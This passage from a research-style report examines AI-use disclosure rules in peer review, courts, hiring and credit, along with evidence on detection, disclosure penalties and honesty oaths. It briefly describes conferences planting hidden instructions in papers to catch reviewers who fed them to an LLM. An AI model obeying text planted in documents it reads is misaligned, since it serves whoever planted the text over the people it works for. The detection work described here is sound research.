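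The phrases may also matter because, according to The Transmitter, they included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. If NeurIPS used the same phrases for every paper, it lost the protection of a random draw, and a reviewer who naturally wrote that way could match them in every review. NeurIPS may have had other safeguards, but the organisers declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the method less effective. That concern is reasonable, though ICML published its error rate.

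### Checking authors' declarations with a classifier

The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, combined attestation with detection. Authors had to write the paper substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. They also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The organisers then ran the detector Pangram on all 969 submissions, and 273 scored 100%.

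They repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words so that a few AI-written sentences would not cause a long passage to be flagged. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They rejected 178 papers and, for another 123, asked the authors for proof that they had complied.

| Share of windows flagged | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
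| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers including one above this threshold | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or didn't declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for proof | 123 |

The declaration made a difference for the 22 papers in the third row. A paper that scored 60% could stay under consideration if its author admitted to using AI, but was dropped if the author denied it or said nothing. This gives authors a reason to be honest, which few disclosure rules do. For the other 279 papers, the score mattered much more than the declaration.

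Authors who had to provide proof needed a version history with a draft from before they used AI, another from just after the main AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI hadn't added substantive content and that people had checked its work. An honest author who hadn't kept old drafts might be unable to prove this. The organisers accepted well-motivated alternatives, but they normally allowed no appeals for the 178 rejected papers.

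The organisers had some good evidence for their thresholds. They ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. That shows Pangram rarely flags papers written without AI, but the authors they were checking were allowed to use AI for copy-editing. The organisers tested permitted edits on only ten short passages. Pangram flagged none of them, but with a sample that small, the true error rate for such passages could be above 20%.

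Saha and colleagues' 3.1% is a better estimate for polished text. They note that if errors in different windows were independent, Pangram would be very unlikely to wrongly flag half a paper. But one author usually writes in one style, so a classifier that is wrong about one window may be wrong about many. Their data can't show how often that happens.

According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, one rejected author ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. The author argued that such scores don't prove that an LLM wrote the papers. None of the scores would have led to rejection without other evidence. But the paper that scored 69% would have been rejected if the track's settings gave the same score and its authors had denied using AI.

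Critics of classifiers often worry about people who write in a second language. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia cite earlier research in which detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often. In the AACR study, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as authors elsewhere to have their text flagged. Since the software flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, most of that gap probably reflects real use of AI, including for translation. A rule against AI-written text will therefore affect authors outside English-speaking countries more, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

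### Invented citations in court

Courts seldom need a classifier, because LLMs sometimes invent cases and anyone can look up a case. The opposing side also has a strong reason to check. Lawyers caught the errors in Judge Neals's opinion this way, and the same kind of check led Canada's Federal Court to question the lawyer in *Hussein*.

A citation to a nonexistent case is very good evidence that nobody checked it. It is slightly weaker evidence of AI use, since people also miscopy citations, but a person is unlikely to invent a plausible case name, court and quotation. The citation can't show who used the AI or how much of the brief the AI wrote.

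Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It listed more than 500 by the end of 2025 and has grown since. The database shows how courts respond to such material, but not how many lawyers use AI without disclosing it. It leaves out lawyers who used AI but checked their citations, as well as false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. The total could also rise because judges have become more alert, even if lawyers are no more careless.

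### Scores that leave no trace

None of these methods works on a hiring or credit score. A rejected applicant may receive a standard letter that a person wrote years ago, and running it through a classifier wouldn't reveal anything about the software that ranked the applications. A rejection that arrives at three in the morning, minutes after someone applied, suggests automation, but it doesn't show whether the software scored the applicant or only checked for a work permit.

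Researchers could send an employer pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age. This can reveal unequal treatment, but the result would look much the same whether software or a recruiter was responsible.

Finding undisclosed use therefore depends on people who can demand records. An examiner can ask a bank for its model, and a state attorney general can investigate a lender, as happened with Earnest. In a lawsuit, the court can order a company to hand over documents, and the applicants suing Eightfold may learn this way what its software did with their data. But an applicant usually needs some reason to suspect a particular company before suing it. Regulators that rely mainly on complaints, such as New York City's, also need someone to suspect a company first.

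## Why people do not disclose

Outsiders have few ways to detect undisclosed AI use, so people who keep quiet about it will usually get away with it. That is one reason to stay silent, but it may not be the main one. Some people don't realise that their use counts, and others use AI so routinely that they don't think to mention it. The right remedy depends on the reason, since heavier sanctions do little when a lawyer has never heard of the rule, and a clearer form won't help when someone is hiding AI use on purpose.

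### What silence costs

A purely self-interested person compares two costs. Disclosure may cost some time, embarrassment or goodwill, while silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out. Disclosure is therefore in that person's interest only if:

cost of disclosure ≤ chance of detection × sanction

Canada's Federal Court ordered one lawyer to pay $100 in a case of undisclosed AI use. Another lawyer who expects the same sanction and a 1-in-100 chance of detection faces an expected cost of $1 for not disclosing. At $300 an hour, $1 pays for 12 seconds of the lawyer's time, too little to write the declaration. The 1-in-100 chance is an assumption, and the real chance is probably much lower for a lawyer who checks every citation. A $5,000 sanction would raise the expected cost to $50, which might still be less than the lawyer expects to lose if disclosure makes the judge trust the brief less.

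ICML's reviewers had more at stake, since the conference could reject their own papers. A reviewer who values a submission at $5,000 would face an expected cost of $50 at a 1-in-100 chance of detection, or $500 at 1 in 10. Reviewers could also have asked for the policy that allowed some LLM use. Yet the conference caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to use none. Some may have thought that nobody would check. But they had so much to lose that copying a chatbot's answer seems at least as likely to have come from habit or carelessness as from calculation.

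The model leaves out conscience and professional standing. Many people would disclose AI use because they think hiding it is wrong, and a lawyer may fear a critical published decision far more than having to pay $100. The model also assumes that people know the rule and have some idea of the odds. Still, consequences clearly matter to some people, such as the ICML reviewers who admitted using an LLM despite the ban when an anonymous survey let them do so without penalty.

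### What people lose by admitting it

People who admit using AI can lose trust or be treated worse, an effect called the disclosure penalty. The best-known evidence for it comes from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, described in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). The participants, who included legal analysts and hiring managers, put less trust in people who disclosed AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the person said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed it.

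Schilke told Ober that trust falls even further when someone else exposes the AI use. Whether this makes disclosure the better choice depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose exposure would destroy all of the students' trust, while an admission would reduce it by 16%. If the professor cares only about trust, silence is still the better choice when the chance of exposure is below 16%.

In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the cause. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half of them learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and their trust in the director was about 15% lower than the other half's (2.38 against 2.81), or almost half a standard deviation. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing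 to nearly twice as large as measured. People may also particularly resent a manager for delegating a dismissal letter. The researchers report that a replication confirmed the result, but it used the same design.

They argue that disclosure makes a person's way of working seem unusual, which makes the person seem less committed and less authentic. If so, the penalty should shrink where AI use is normal, and two experiments with software engineers suggest that it does. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company. Engineers there rated colleagues who used AI as 9% less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves and 0.02 among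 those who had.

Butler and colleagues had 447 engineers at Microsoft, where almost everyone uses AI to write code, each review the same four pieces of code. They randomly varied whether the code was labeled as written with AI and whether its author was labeled as junior or senior. The AI label had no statistically significant effect on ratings of the author's competence (a drop of 0.07 standard deviations), but the junior label lowered them.

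That result is less conclusive than it looks, because the AI label was part of the short message describing the code and the researchers did not check whether each participant noticed it. If half of them missed it, the effect on the others could be about twice as large, and the experiment would no longer rule out a penalty like the one in China. Most of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

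There is less evidence for peer review. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues say they know of no study testing whether an AI-use statement by itself changes a human reviewer's rating. They instead had six AI models rate 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changing only the statement. None of the models gave significantly different ratings when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, code or research than when it denied any AI use. All six gave lower ratings on average when it said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review.

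Where that last penalty was significant, an extra 8 to 18 of every 100 accepted papers lost their place when they disclosed the agent's role, in a simulation where one AI reviewer made all the decisions. Authors whose agent ran the experiments would therefore have a reason to be vague with these reviewers, while those who used AI only to polish the text would have no reason to hide it.

Human experts may react differently. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar and colleagues had machine-learning experts rate three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one written by an LLM, and one written by people with LLM editing. According to Leysen and colleagues, experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than did experts who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version. *LLM or Human?* also cites research in which readers who learned that AI had been used trusted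 the text's quality just as much but thought its writer less qualified. Such a penalty may matter less at a conference that hides authors' names from reviewers than in court, where a lawyer signs the brief.

Recruiters' reactions were mixed as well. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, asked 401 recruiters to rate cover letters that students had written with or without ChatGPT in 2024. Telling recruiters which letters had been written with ChatGPT made no difference on average. But when told, they rated strong letters written without it more highly and were more likely to want to interview the writers. A good applicant who admits to using AI may therefore miss out on a higher rating, but not be marked down.

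People can also benefit from not disclosing their AI use. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines a cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Employers could not see who had used the tool. Access to it made letters better tailored to the job, and there is suggestive evidence that it helped people get replies. *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment* (Qiu and Wang, 2024) is a registered experiment designed to separate the effect of using AI on a cover letter from the effect of recruiters believing that the applicant used it. Its registry entry gives no results yet.

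The penalty seems real where AI use looks unusual or AI did most of the work. It is small, and perhaps absent, when people who use AI judge someone who had a little help. But people decide whether to disclose based on the penalty they expect. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and another feared that people would think "that I didn't do any work". Some were more willing to disclose if they could explain how little they had used AI, which a tick box doesn't allow.

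### When silence should give people away

Economic theory offers a reason to expect far more disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may reveal it even when no law requires it. Buyers assume that a seller who says nothing is hiding poor quality, so every seller whose product is better than the worst has a reason to disclose.

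Suppose five authors submit papers in which AI wrote 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the text. The editor prefers less AI text and assumes that each paper without a disclosure has the average AI share of all such papers. Authors disclose if their own paper's share is below that average.

| Round | Shares of authors still silent | Editor's assumption | Who then discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 50% | Authors with 0% and 25% |
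| 2 | 50%, 75%, 100% | 75% | Author with 50% |
| 3 | 75%, 100% | 87.5% | Author with 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | Nobody |

The last author can stay silent, but the editor now knows that AI wrote the whole paper. No rule or sanction was necessary.

This works only if the editor can check the statements. Otherwise, the author with 100% can claim 0%, and the editor can't tell an honest claim of 0% from a false one. In Abbas Nejad and colleagues' experiment, the researchers controlled students' access to ChatGPT and told recruiters which letters were written without it, so the recruiters rewarded the strong letters among them. Outside the experiment, applicants who used AI can write "I did not use AI" as easily as those who didn't.

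The editor must also notice that a statement is missing and draw the right conclusion, which people often fail to do. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold a number. Players tended to withhold unfavourable numbers, and many of their counterparts were not suspicious enough of silence. A busy editor who isn't looking for an AI statement may not react to its absence at all.

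Even a suspicious reader may be unable to interpret silence if it has innocent explanations. A New York employer that posts no notice, for example, may not be covered by the law. If most employers without notices aren't covered, it would be a mistake to assume that an employer without a notice is hiding something, and those that are can go unnoticed.

### Not knowing what counts

Many people never consider the drawbacks of disclosing, because they don't think they have anything to disclose. Before building their disclosure form, Ahmetoglu and colleagues held design sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written an AI statement. One participant, who used AI to improve the language of papers, said "it would never cross my mind to declare that", then remembered also asking AI for catchier titles. Another wanted "a clear threshold". In the later test of the form, one author first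 thought that no disclosure was necessary but decided while filling it in that translation tools and advanced grammar checkers counted.

Writers are also less likely than readers to think AI use needs disclosing. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people to imagine either reading or writing a text, described how the writer had used AI, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. The odds of saying yes were about 80% lower for those imagining themselves as writers. For example, if 70% of readers said yes, about 32% of writers would.

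That gap appeared when the AI took the lead. It almost disappeared when the writer had deliberately steered the AI, because readers then cared less about disclosure and writers, if anything, cared slightly more. Writers may therefore see the least need to disclose when readers most want them to. However, the participants were only imagining these situations, and real writers would also have their reputations to consider.

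People may also see no point in declaring something that nearly everyone accepts. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, more than 90% thought it acceptable to use AI for editing and translation under at least some conditions (cited in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, 2026). *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research* (Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki, 2025) found that scholars considered disclosure important but rarely did it, and disagreed about which activities most required it. Most wanted institutions to set the rules instead of leaving the decision to individuals.

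But people sometimes disclose a use even when they think it hardly needs disclosing. Computer scientists rate editing for readability among the uses that least need disclosure, yet 96.5% of the AI statements that Mohapatra and Pruthi found in ICLR 2026 submissions mentioned it. Authors may have done so because they risked rejection for hiding any LLM use.

Authors also had wording to copy. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. According to the statement, the LLM was used only to polish the language and did not contribute to the ideas or methods. This could be true of all 95 papers, but few authors can have written the statement specifically about their own paper. A detector classified it as AI-generated.

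Even authors who know the rule may forget how they used AI. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants worked on some tasks with AI and some without. A week later they often misremembered whether an idea or sentence was theirs or the AI's, especially if they had mixed the two. Researchers may take months to write a paper, and by then AI suggestions in a word processor can be as hard to recall as spelling corrections. Another possible reason for not disclosing AI use is that it has become normal, according to a survey of 777 researchers cited by Mohapatra and Pruthi.

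If habit and forgetfulness cause much of the nondisclosure, requiring everyone to write something should help. ICLR required an AI-use section in every paper for 2027. A year earlier, only 64% of submissions had any AI statement. Leysen and colleagues read the sections of 160 randomly chosen 2027 submissions. None said that no AI was used, though one mentioned AI only as part of its method. Twenty-four reported that AI had done research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own.

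The comparison is imperfect, because AI use probably grew in between and the sample included only papers that had the section. Some authors also used vague wording, such as "assist with writing this paper", which could mean anything from fixing commas to drafting the results. Still, the comparison suggests that many of the authors who said nothing in 2026 had no strong wish to hide their AI use. That may be less true of lawyers or medical researchers, who have more reason to expect readers to hold AI use against them.

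### Whether signing makes people more honest

Many rules also ask for a signature or a tick, partly in the hope that it will make people more honest. Research once seemed to offer an easy way to strengthen this effect. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people answered more honestly if they signed at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In an experiment with a car insurer, customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles. The researchers took this as a sign of honesty, because higher mileage can mean a higher premium.

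The original researchers and two others tested the finding again in six new experiments, including a direct replication with 1,235 people, and signing first made no difference (*Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). In 2021 outside researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

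Those studies were about where people sign, so they can't settle whether signing is better than not signing. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested that more directly in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*. They had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, and others took none. Ten of the oaths significantly increased honest reporting, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved tax evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, so a journal that writes its own oath shouldn't assume it will work.

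An oath may also do less for AI disclosure than it did for tax. The players knew exactly what they had earned and reported it soon after promising to be honest. A reviewer may agree to avoid LLMs weeks before opening the first paper. And an author who believes that polishing doesn't count as AI use won't declare it, even after promising to be honest.

The closest evidence from peer review is ICML's trial, in which the ban changed some reviewers' behaviour. But the ban combined a stricter rule, a promise and a threat of sanctions, so we can't tell how much the promise contributed. A journal could test this by randomly varying the wording beside the tick box, keeping the rule and sanctions the same, and comparing the declarations with what a detector finds in the text.

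## What changes once AI use is disclosed

Even with full compliance, disclosure rules would improve decisions only if people could use what they learned, or if gatekeepers worked differently because they had to disclose. The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which real applicants or borrowers have something at stake. Laboratory experiments, including online ones about hypothetical jobs, can isolate causes but are a weaker guide to what people do in practice. Conclusions about courts and refusal letters are mostly inferred from experiments on other topics.

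### Who applies after hearing about AI

Telling applicants about AI can change who completes an application. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports a field experiment, begun in late 2021, in which 726 people who expressed interest in a real web developer job in the United States were invited to answer five written interview questions. The researchers randomly told applicants that either AI software or a hiring team would evaluate their answers. Compared with expecting human evaluators, expecting AI raised women's completion rate by about 18 percentage points, from 52%, and lowered men's by 13 points, from 60%. The overall completion rate did not change significantly, and the qualifications of those who finished did not get worse.

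The researchers also surveyed 129 people who worked in the US tech industry. Women expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI, while men expected about the same from both. That may explain why the AI notice encouraged women, at least in an industry where most applicants are men.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger field experiment that found a smaller effect. In 2024, the researchers invited 2,535 applicants for tech jobs to record answers to interview questions. They told some applicants that AI would assess the recordings and others that a hiring team would. Completion was about 3 percentage points lower in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6 or 7 points to a rise of 1. The recorded format put off far more people. Only 40% completed a recorded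 interview, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. Another group only had to confirm that they were still interested, and 85% did.

In a laboratory experiment, AI evaluation deterred women as well as men. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, had participants write a job application and then decide whether to enter it in a competition for money. The share of women who entered was 4.6 percentage points lower when ChatGPT alone would judge the entries than when a person would, and the share of men was 3.2 points lower. Fewer people also entered when human and AI judgement were combined. The women who most disliked competition were the most likely to stay away, although ChatGPT rated their applications higher than any other group's. Disclosing AI use can therefore deter people who would have done well.

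These results may differ because women applying for tech jobs have more reason to expect bias from recruiters than participants in an online game do. The game also showed everyone all four ways of judging the entries, which may have made them think harder about the judge than they would when applying for a single job.

Participants in all three experiments were told who or what would assess them. A disclosure law, by contrast, gives notice to people who would otherwise be told nothing and make their own guesses. In one survey, 1,421 applicants had taken a recruitment company's game-based test without being told who or what assessed them. Their average guess was 4.7 on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm). A notice may change little for applicants who already assume that software will judge them.

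### How applicants present themselves

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) covers 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expect AI to assess them describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, because they believe AI gives more weight to analytical ability.

Most of this evidence comes from the laboratory. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach to a task as more analytical (6.0 against 5.6 out of 7) and less intuitive (4.2 against 4.8) than those who expected a human. In another study, people who described themselves without expecting any assessment also came across as less analytical than those who expected AI, so the AI notice moved people away from how they would normally describe themselves.

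The one test with real job applications was weaker. The researchers advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. Applicants for the AI-assessed job rated themselves as slightly more analytical (4.4 against 4.0), but the researchers could not guarantee that they had assigned the 278 applicants randomly. They also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which encourages people to adapt their answers.

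If the effect is real, a notice meant to protect applicants could make their answers less informative. It could also hurt applicants who guess wrongly about what the software rewards. Someone applying for a customer service job might play down their warmth to get a better score from software that rates teamwork. New York City's notice may reduce this problem because it must state which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses, whereas Colorado's need not. None of these studies tested whether such details help.

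### Whether people use opt-outs and human review

Job seekers say they want ways to avoid or challenge AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied the systems' features and measured how much each feature raised the chance that someone would choose a system.

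| Feature | Increase in chance of choosing the system |
|---|---|
| Fall in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Job seekers valued re-review about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it much more at the higher rate, when a qualified applicant would be three times as likely to need it. Wang and colleagues think people may value such rights partly for their own sake. Or participants may not have thought through how often they would need a re-review. In either case, applicants may welcome a right that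 rarely changes a decision.

People don't always act on such preferences. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), which reports a field experiment with 70,000 applicants, found that those interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive a job offer than those interviewed by a recruiter. A third group could choose between the two, and 78% chose the AI, according to an earlier summary of the experiment in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). In a hiring-software company's survey, though, 38% of candidates said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview (Fortune, 2026).

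Human recruiters evaluated every interview, and the applicants knew they would, according to *Are AI Interviews Better?*, a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview with Jabarian. So it doesn't follow that 78% would also let software decide whether to hire them. Convenience probably mattered too, since the AI could interview applicants at any time.

The choice can also count against applicants, because those with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI interviewer and an employer could treat that as a sign of weakness. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on data from the same experiment, in which employers do this. In the model, stronger applicants gain, while weaker ones do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. If the model is right, an employer offering an opt-out should hide who used it from the people making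 the hiring decision.

There is much less evidence on how often people opt out of AI screening or request human review under existing laws. New York employers can usually refuse such requests, and Local Law 144 doesn't require them to publish how many they receive. Employment lawyers and researchers cited by NYSSCPA, an accountants' professional body, also warn that nobody may read the application of someone who opts out, because companies don't have to read every application.

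Human review after a rejection may please applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. But an employer could gain that goodwill even if its reviews never reversed a decision.

### Borrowers who learn why

A refusal letter can help a borrower correct an error only if the borrower reads it, recognises the error and disputes it. A borrower whose lender relied on a credit report has 60 days to obtain more details about the negative information, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. In an invented example, if half of the borrowers with an error in their data read the letter, a fifth of those recognise the error, and half of those dispute it, 5% of the errors would lead to a dispute. There seems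 to be little direct evidence on the real figures.

The nearest evidence concerns credit scores rather than refusals. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with over 400,000 student loan borrowers. All of them could log in to the lender's website and see their FICO score, a widely used US credit score, with two factors that explained it, such as a limited credit history. The lender sent messages to only some of them to tell them the score was available. Those borrowers made fewer late payments and their scores rose. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores.

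This is good evidence that some borrowers act on personal information about their credit. But these borrowers already had loans and could watch their scores change over time, while a refused applicant gets one letter after the lender has decided. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing the score from the effects of seeing the two factors or hearing from the lender more often. And most borrowers can at least try to pay on time, but a refusal letter may list "length of credit history", which an applicant can do little about.

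A lender could test its own letters fairly cheaply by randomly sending some refused applicants the usual list of factors and others one that also shows how far they fell short on each. It could then compare how many people in each group disputed an error, applied again and got a loan. An increase in disputes alone wouldn't show that the more detailed letter had helped, because a confusing letter could also cause one.

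### Trust in AI-assisted rulings and reviews

Litigants would probably trust a ruling less if they knew AI had helped write it. This is an inference from the experiments on the disclosure penalty, where the closest case is a professor who used AI for grading. A litigant may react more strongly than a student because more is at stake, or less strongly because a judge has to give reasons.

Lower trust improves decisions only if it leads people to challenge the rulings that contain mistakes. Suppose a court issues 100 rulings with AI help and five contain a serious mistake. If all 100 carry the same AI disclosure, the losing parties have no reason to suspect those five more than the others, and most of the extra challenges will be to sound rulings. If the court instead says that AI summarised a particular witness's testimony, the parties can compare that summary with the transcript.

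Courts might gain more trust by letting the parties respond. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people judged a procedure as fairer when they had a say, even if it came too late to affect the decision. A judge who shows the parties an AI summary before ruling would give them a say that could still affect the decision. An experiment could test whether this would offset the trust lost by admitting AI use.

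Authors can already read and answer the whole review, so a label disclosing AI use would tell them less about what to contest. It might affect the editor more, for example by making an accurate criticism easier to dismiss.

### Employers that dropped their tools

Columbia News Service reported that some employers stopped using AI after Local Law 144. Its main source was one employment lawyer, Michael Schulman, who described what clients had said. His account is plausible, but it doesn't show how many employers stopped or whether they would have done so without the law.

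It is also unclear whether their hiring became fairer. Some of Schulman's clients worried that giving up AI would make their candidate pool less diverse, and two field experiments suggest that this can happen. In the web developer experiment, professional evaluators gave women lower scores than men when they could see applicants' names, but not when they could also see scores from AI software. In Avery and colleagues' experiment with recorded interviews, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on AI scores than on those based on recruiters' scores.

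The AI scores in the second experiment also predicted at least twice as well which applicants would do well in the job market over the next year. But some employers that later hired them may have used similar software. If so, the result partly reflects how similarly AI tools score applicants, rather than how well they identify the best workers.

Both experiments tested popular commercial tools, and other tools may be worse than the recruiters they assist. An employer may well improve its hiring by dropping a biased tool, but if it drops a fairly good one to avoid an audit, it will rely more on unaudited recruiters.

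### Why good published audits don't show that bias fell

*Null Compliance* found that 96% of published impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits they studied. The samples differ, and the first figure is a share of ratios while the second is a share of audits, each of which contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios and each independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 56%.

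Neither figure shows whether the law reduced bias. Suppose that in each of two cities, 100 employers audit their tools and 40 find a ratio below 0.8. In the first city, all 40 switch to a fairer tool, and 25 of the 100 employers then publish their audits. In the second, the 40 change nothing and keep their results private, while 25 of the other 60 publish. The public sees 25 good audits in both cities, but employers' tools became fairer only in the first.

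Some New York employers may well be withholding audits because the results are bad. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the *Null Compliance* study, mentions other research suggesting that many hiring tools don't reach an impact ratio of 0.8, and employers that publish bad results risk lawsuits. Columbia News Service reports that two companies removed audits they had posted. Still, none of this shows how many employers are hiding bad results.

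Comparing one year's audits with the next doesn't reliably show whether the tools improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, but only 13 had a follow-up from 2024. If employers with poor results were more likely to stop publishing, the average result would improve even if no tool had changed. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

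Readers can learn very little about the tool from some audits. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some audits gave fictional applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of each group above the median, so the ratios will usually be close to 1 however biased the tool is.

The results are also uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all of those applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic, but even under a milder one the share was 28%. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

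### Judges who read warnings

Some indirect evidence suggests that the warnings Wisconsin requires might lead judges to give COMPAS risk scores less weight. In their paper on the web developer job, Avery and colleagues cite studies in which algorithms affected judges' bail decisions, and others in which people discounted an algorithm's advice after learning that it was imperfect. But the bail studies didn't examine warnings, and judges who see risk scores every week may stop noticing a standard warning.

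Even if judges notice the warnings, giving every score less weight can hurt some defendants. It helps those whom the software wrongly rates as high risk, but those it correctly rates as low risk can lose some of the benefit of a favourable score.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court began requiring the warnings in 2016. Researchers could compare sentences for similar offenders before and after the ruling, and check whether sentences changed in the same way in states without it. If the warnings worked, sentences should depend less on the scores after the ruling. But the ruling also restricted how judges could use the scores, so this comparison couldn't fully separate the effect of the warnings from that of the restrictions. An experiment could isolate the effect of the warnings by giving judges identical case files with and without them.

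### Editors' decisions and the NeurIPS experiment

Editors at the AACR's cancer journals were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI-generated text, according to Evanko and Di Natale. This was true wherever the authors worked, so the difference is not just a result of authors outside English-speaking countries using AI more and being rejected more often.

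This field result isn't evidence about disclosure. The researchers ran their detector on text from the journals' records for 2021 to 2024, and they don't report that editors saw the results when making decisions. Editors may have recognised AI-generated prose and disliked it, or authors with weaker papers may have relied more on AI. To test the effect of disclosure, a journal would have to show authors' AI statements to some editors and hide them from others.

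NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment on AI in reviewing for its 2026 conference (NeurIPS, 2026). Volunteer reviewers would assess each paper under one of three randomly assigned conditions: without AI, with optional use of an LLM built into the reviewing website and little guidance on how to use it, or with more structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of each paper, would then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The plan set out what the organisers would measure but gave no results.

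The design should give a good estimate of whether LLM help improves reviews, at least among volunteers who follow the rules. But some may secretly use an LLM in the first condition, which would make the three conditions look more alike than they are. ICML used hidden instructions to catch hundreds of reviewers who had used an LLM after agreeing not to.

But the experiment can't show what disclosure does, because the area chairs don't know which reviews involved an LLM. NeurIPS could find out by telling a random half of the area chairs. Suppose those who aren't told rate the assisted and unassisted reviews equally, while those who are told give the assisted reviews less weight. If the reviews are equally good, disclosure would be making decisions worse. But disclosure could improve decisions if the assisted reviews are worse in ways that area chairs usually miss, because it could make them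 look more carefully.

### What a decisive study would compare

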